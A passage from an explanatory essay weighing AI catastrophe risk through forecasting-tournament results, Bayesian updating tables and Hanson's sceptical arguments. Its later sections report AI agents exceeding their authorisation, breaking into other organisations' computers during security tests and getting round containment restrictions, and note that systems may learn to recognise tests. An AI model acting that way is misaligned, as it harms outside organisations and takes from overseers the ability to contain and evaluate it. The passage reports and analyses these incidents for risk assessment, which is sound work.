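Both the superforecasters and the experts expected too much of green technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. The median superforecaster thought machines would be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and the median expert thought 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

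Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individually, neither experts nor superforecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, which gives some support to Hanson's outside view. The organisers also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so nobody can yet settle the argument by trusting whoever has the better record.

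AI's surprising test scores should still raise some sceptics' estimates of the risk. Suppose a sceptic gave very capable AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by some date, and a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it did. The overall chance of catastrophe would be 0.1 per cent. Raising the first number to 50 per cent would raise the overall chance only to 0.5 per cent, because test scores don't affect the second number, which people disagree about most.

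In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 experts who answer questions about AI roughly once a month. More of the tournament's own questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks) exists. The institute reports that the tournament's experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and the superforecasters 1 per cent. These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, so even a large error in them would not show that AI is dangerous.

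### When direct evidence should count for more

A reference class provides a starting estimate, and Bayes' rule shows how far evidence about AI itself should move it. The table shows the updated estimate for three starting estimates and three strengths of evidence.

| Starting estimate | Evidence 2 times as likely if the danger is real | 10 times | 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (the sceptical group) | 0.24% | 1.2% | 5.7% |
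| 1.9% (after fifty failures) | 3.8% | 16% | 50% |
| 20% (the concerned group) | 33% | 71% | 93% |

Weak evidence changes people's estimates little, so those estimates depend mostly on the choice of reference class. The class matters less when the evidence is strong, although even evidence in the last column would leave the sceptical group's estimate below 6 per cent. Evidence is strong if it would look very different if the danger were imaginary. Y2K engineers produced strong evidence in this sense when they tested systems with the clocks set forward.

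In 2026 AI developers and outside evaluators reported that AI agents, which carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, had exceeded what they were authorised to do. Some broke into other organisations' computers during security tests, and others got round restrictions meant to contain them. These reports describe what real systems did, so they don't depend on a theory of history or on the reputation of people who predict doom.

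Sceptics can answer that the agents were mostly carrying out tasks people had given them, sometimes in badly configured tests, and that the reports can be explained without an AI that wants power. New software often does things its makers didn't intend, and breaking into a computer is far from killing everyone. People noticed these failures, stopped the agents and began to fix the problem, as supporters of trial and error would expect.

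Suppose such incidents had a 90 per cent chance of happening by now if AI is heading for catastrophe. If they had a 45 per cent chance of happening even if it isn't, they raise an estimate of the risk from 1.9 per cent to 3.8 per cent. If that chance was only 9 per cent, they raise the estimate to 16 per cent. People who disagree about the incidents mostly disagree about how likely they were to happen without a coming catastrophe. The sceptics have a good case that this was likely, because capable software that pursues a goal will probably break some rules even if nothing terrible follows.

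The incidents are stronger evidence against one of Hanson's arguments. He wrote in Quillette that a misbehaving AI mostly harms the organisation that made it and that organisation's customers, so they have good reason to test it carefully. But some of the computers the agents entered belonged to organisations that had neither built the agents nor chosen to use them. Hanson had allowed for harm to outsiders, and suggested that the law should make developers liable for it and perhaps require them to carry insurance.

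The evidence also concerns only part of the argument for AI risk. It makes the early steps in a list like Carlsmith's more believable, because it shows that developers can't yet reliably keep capable systems within limits. It is much weaker evidence that such failures could grow until humanity permanently lost control. No experiment has tested that step, so people still have to judge it by arguments and loose comparisons.

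Repeated tests would be more informative than any single incident. If evaluators gave each new generation of systems the same opportunities to overstep its limits, a fall in how often systems did so would support Hanson's view that ordinary testing can keep up, and a rise would count against it. They would also have to check that a fall wasn't just the result of systems getting better at recognising tests.
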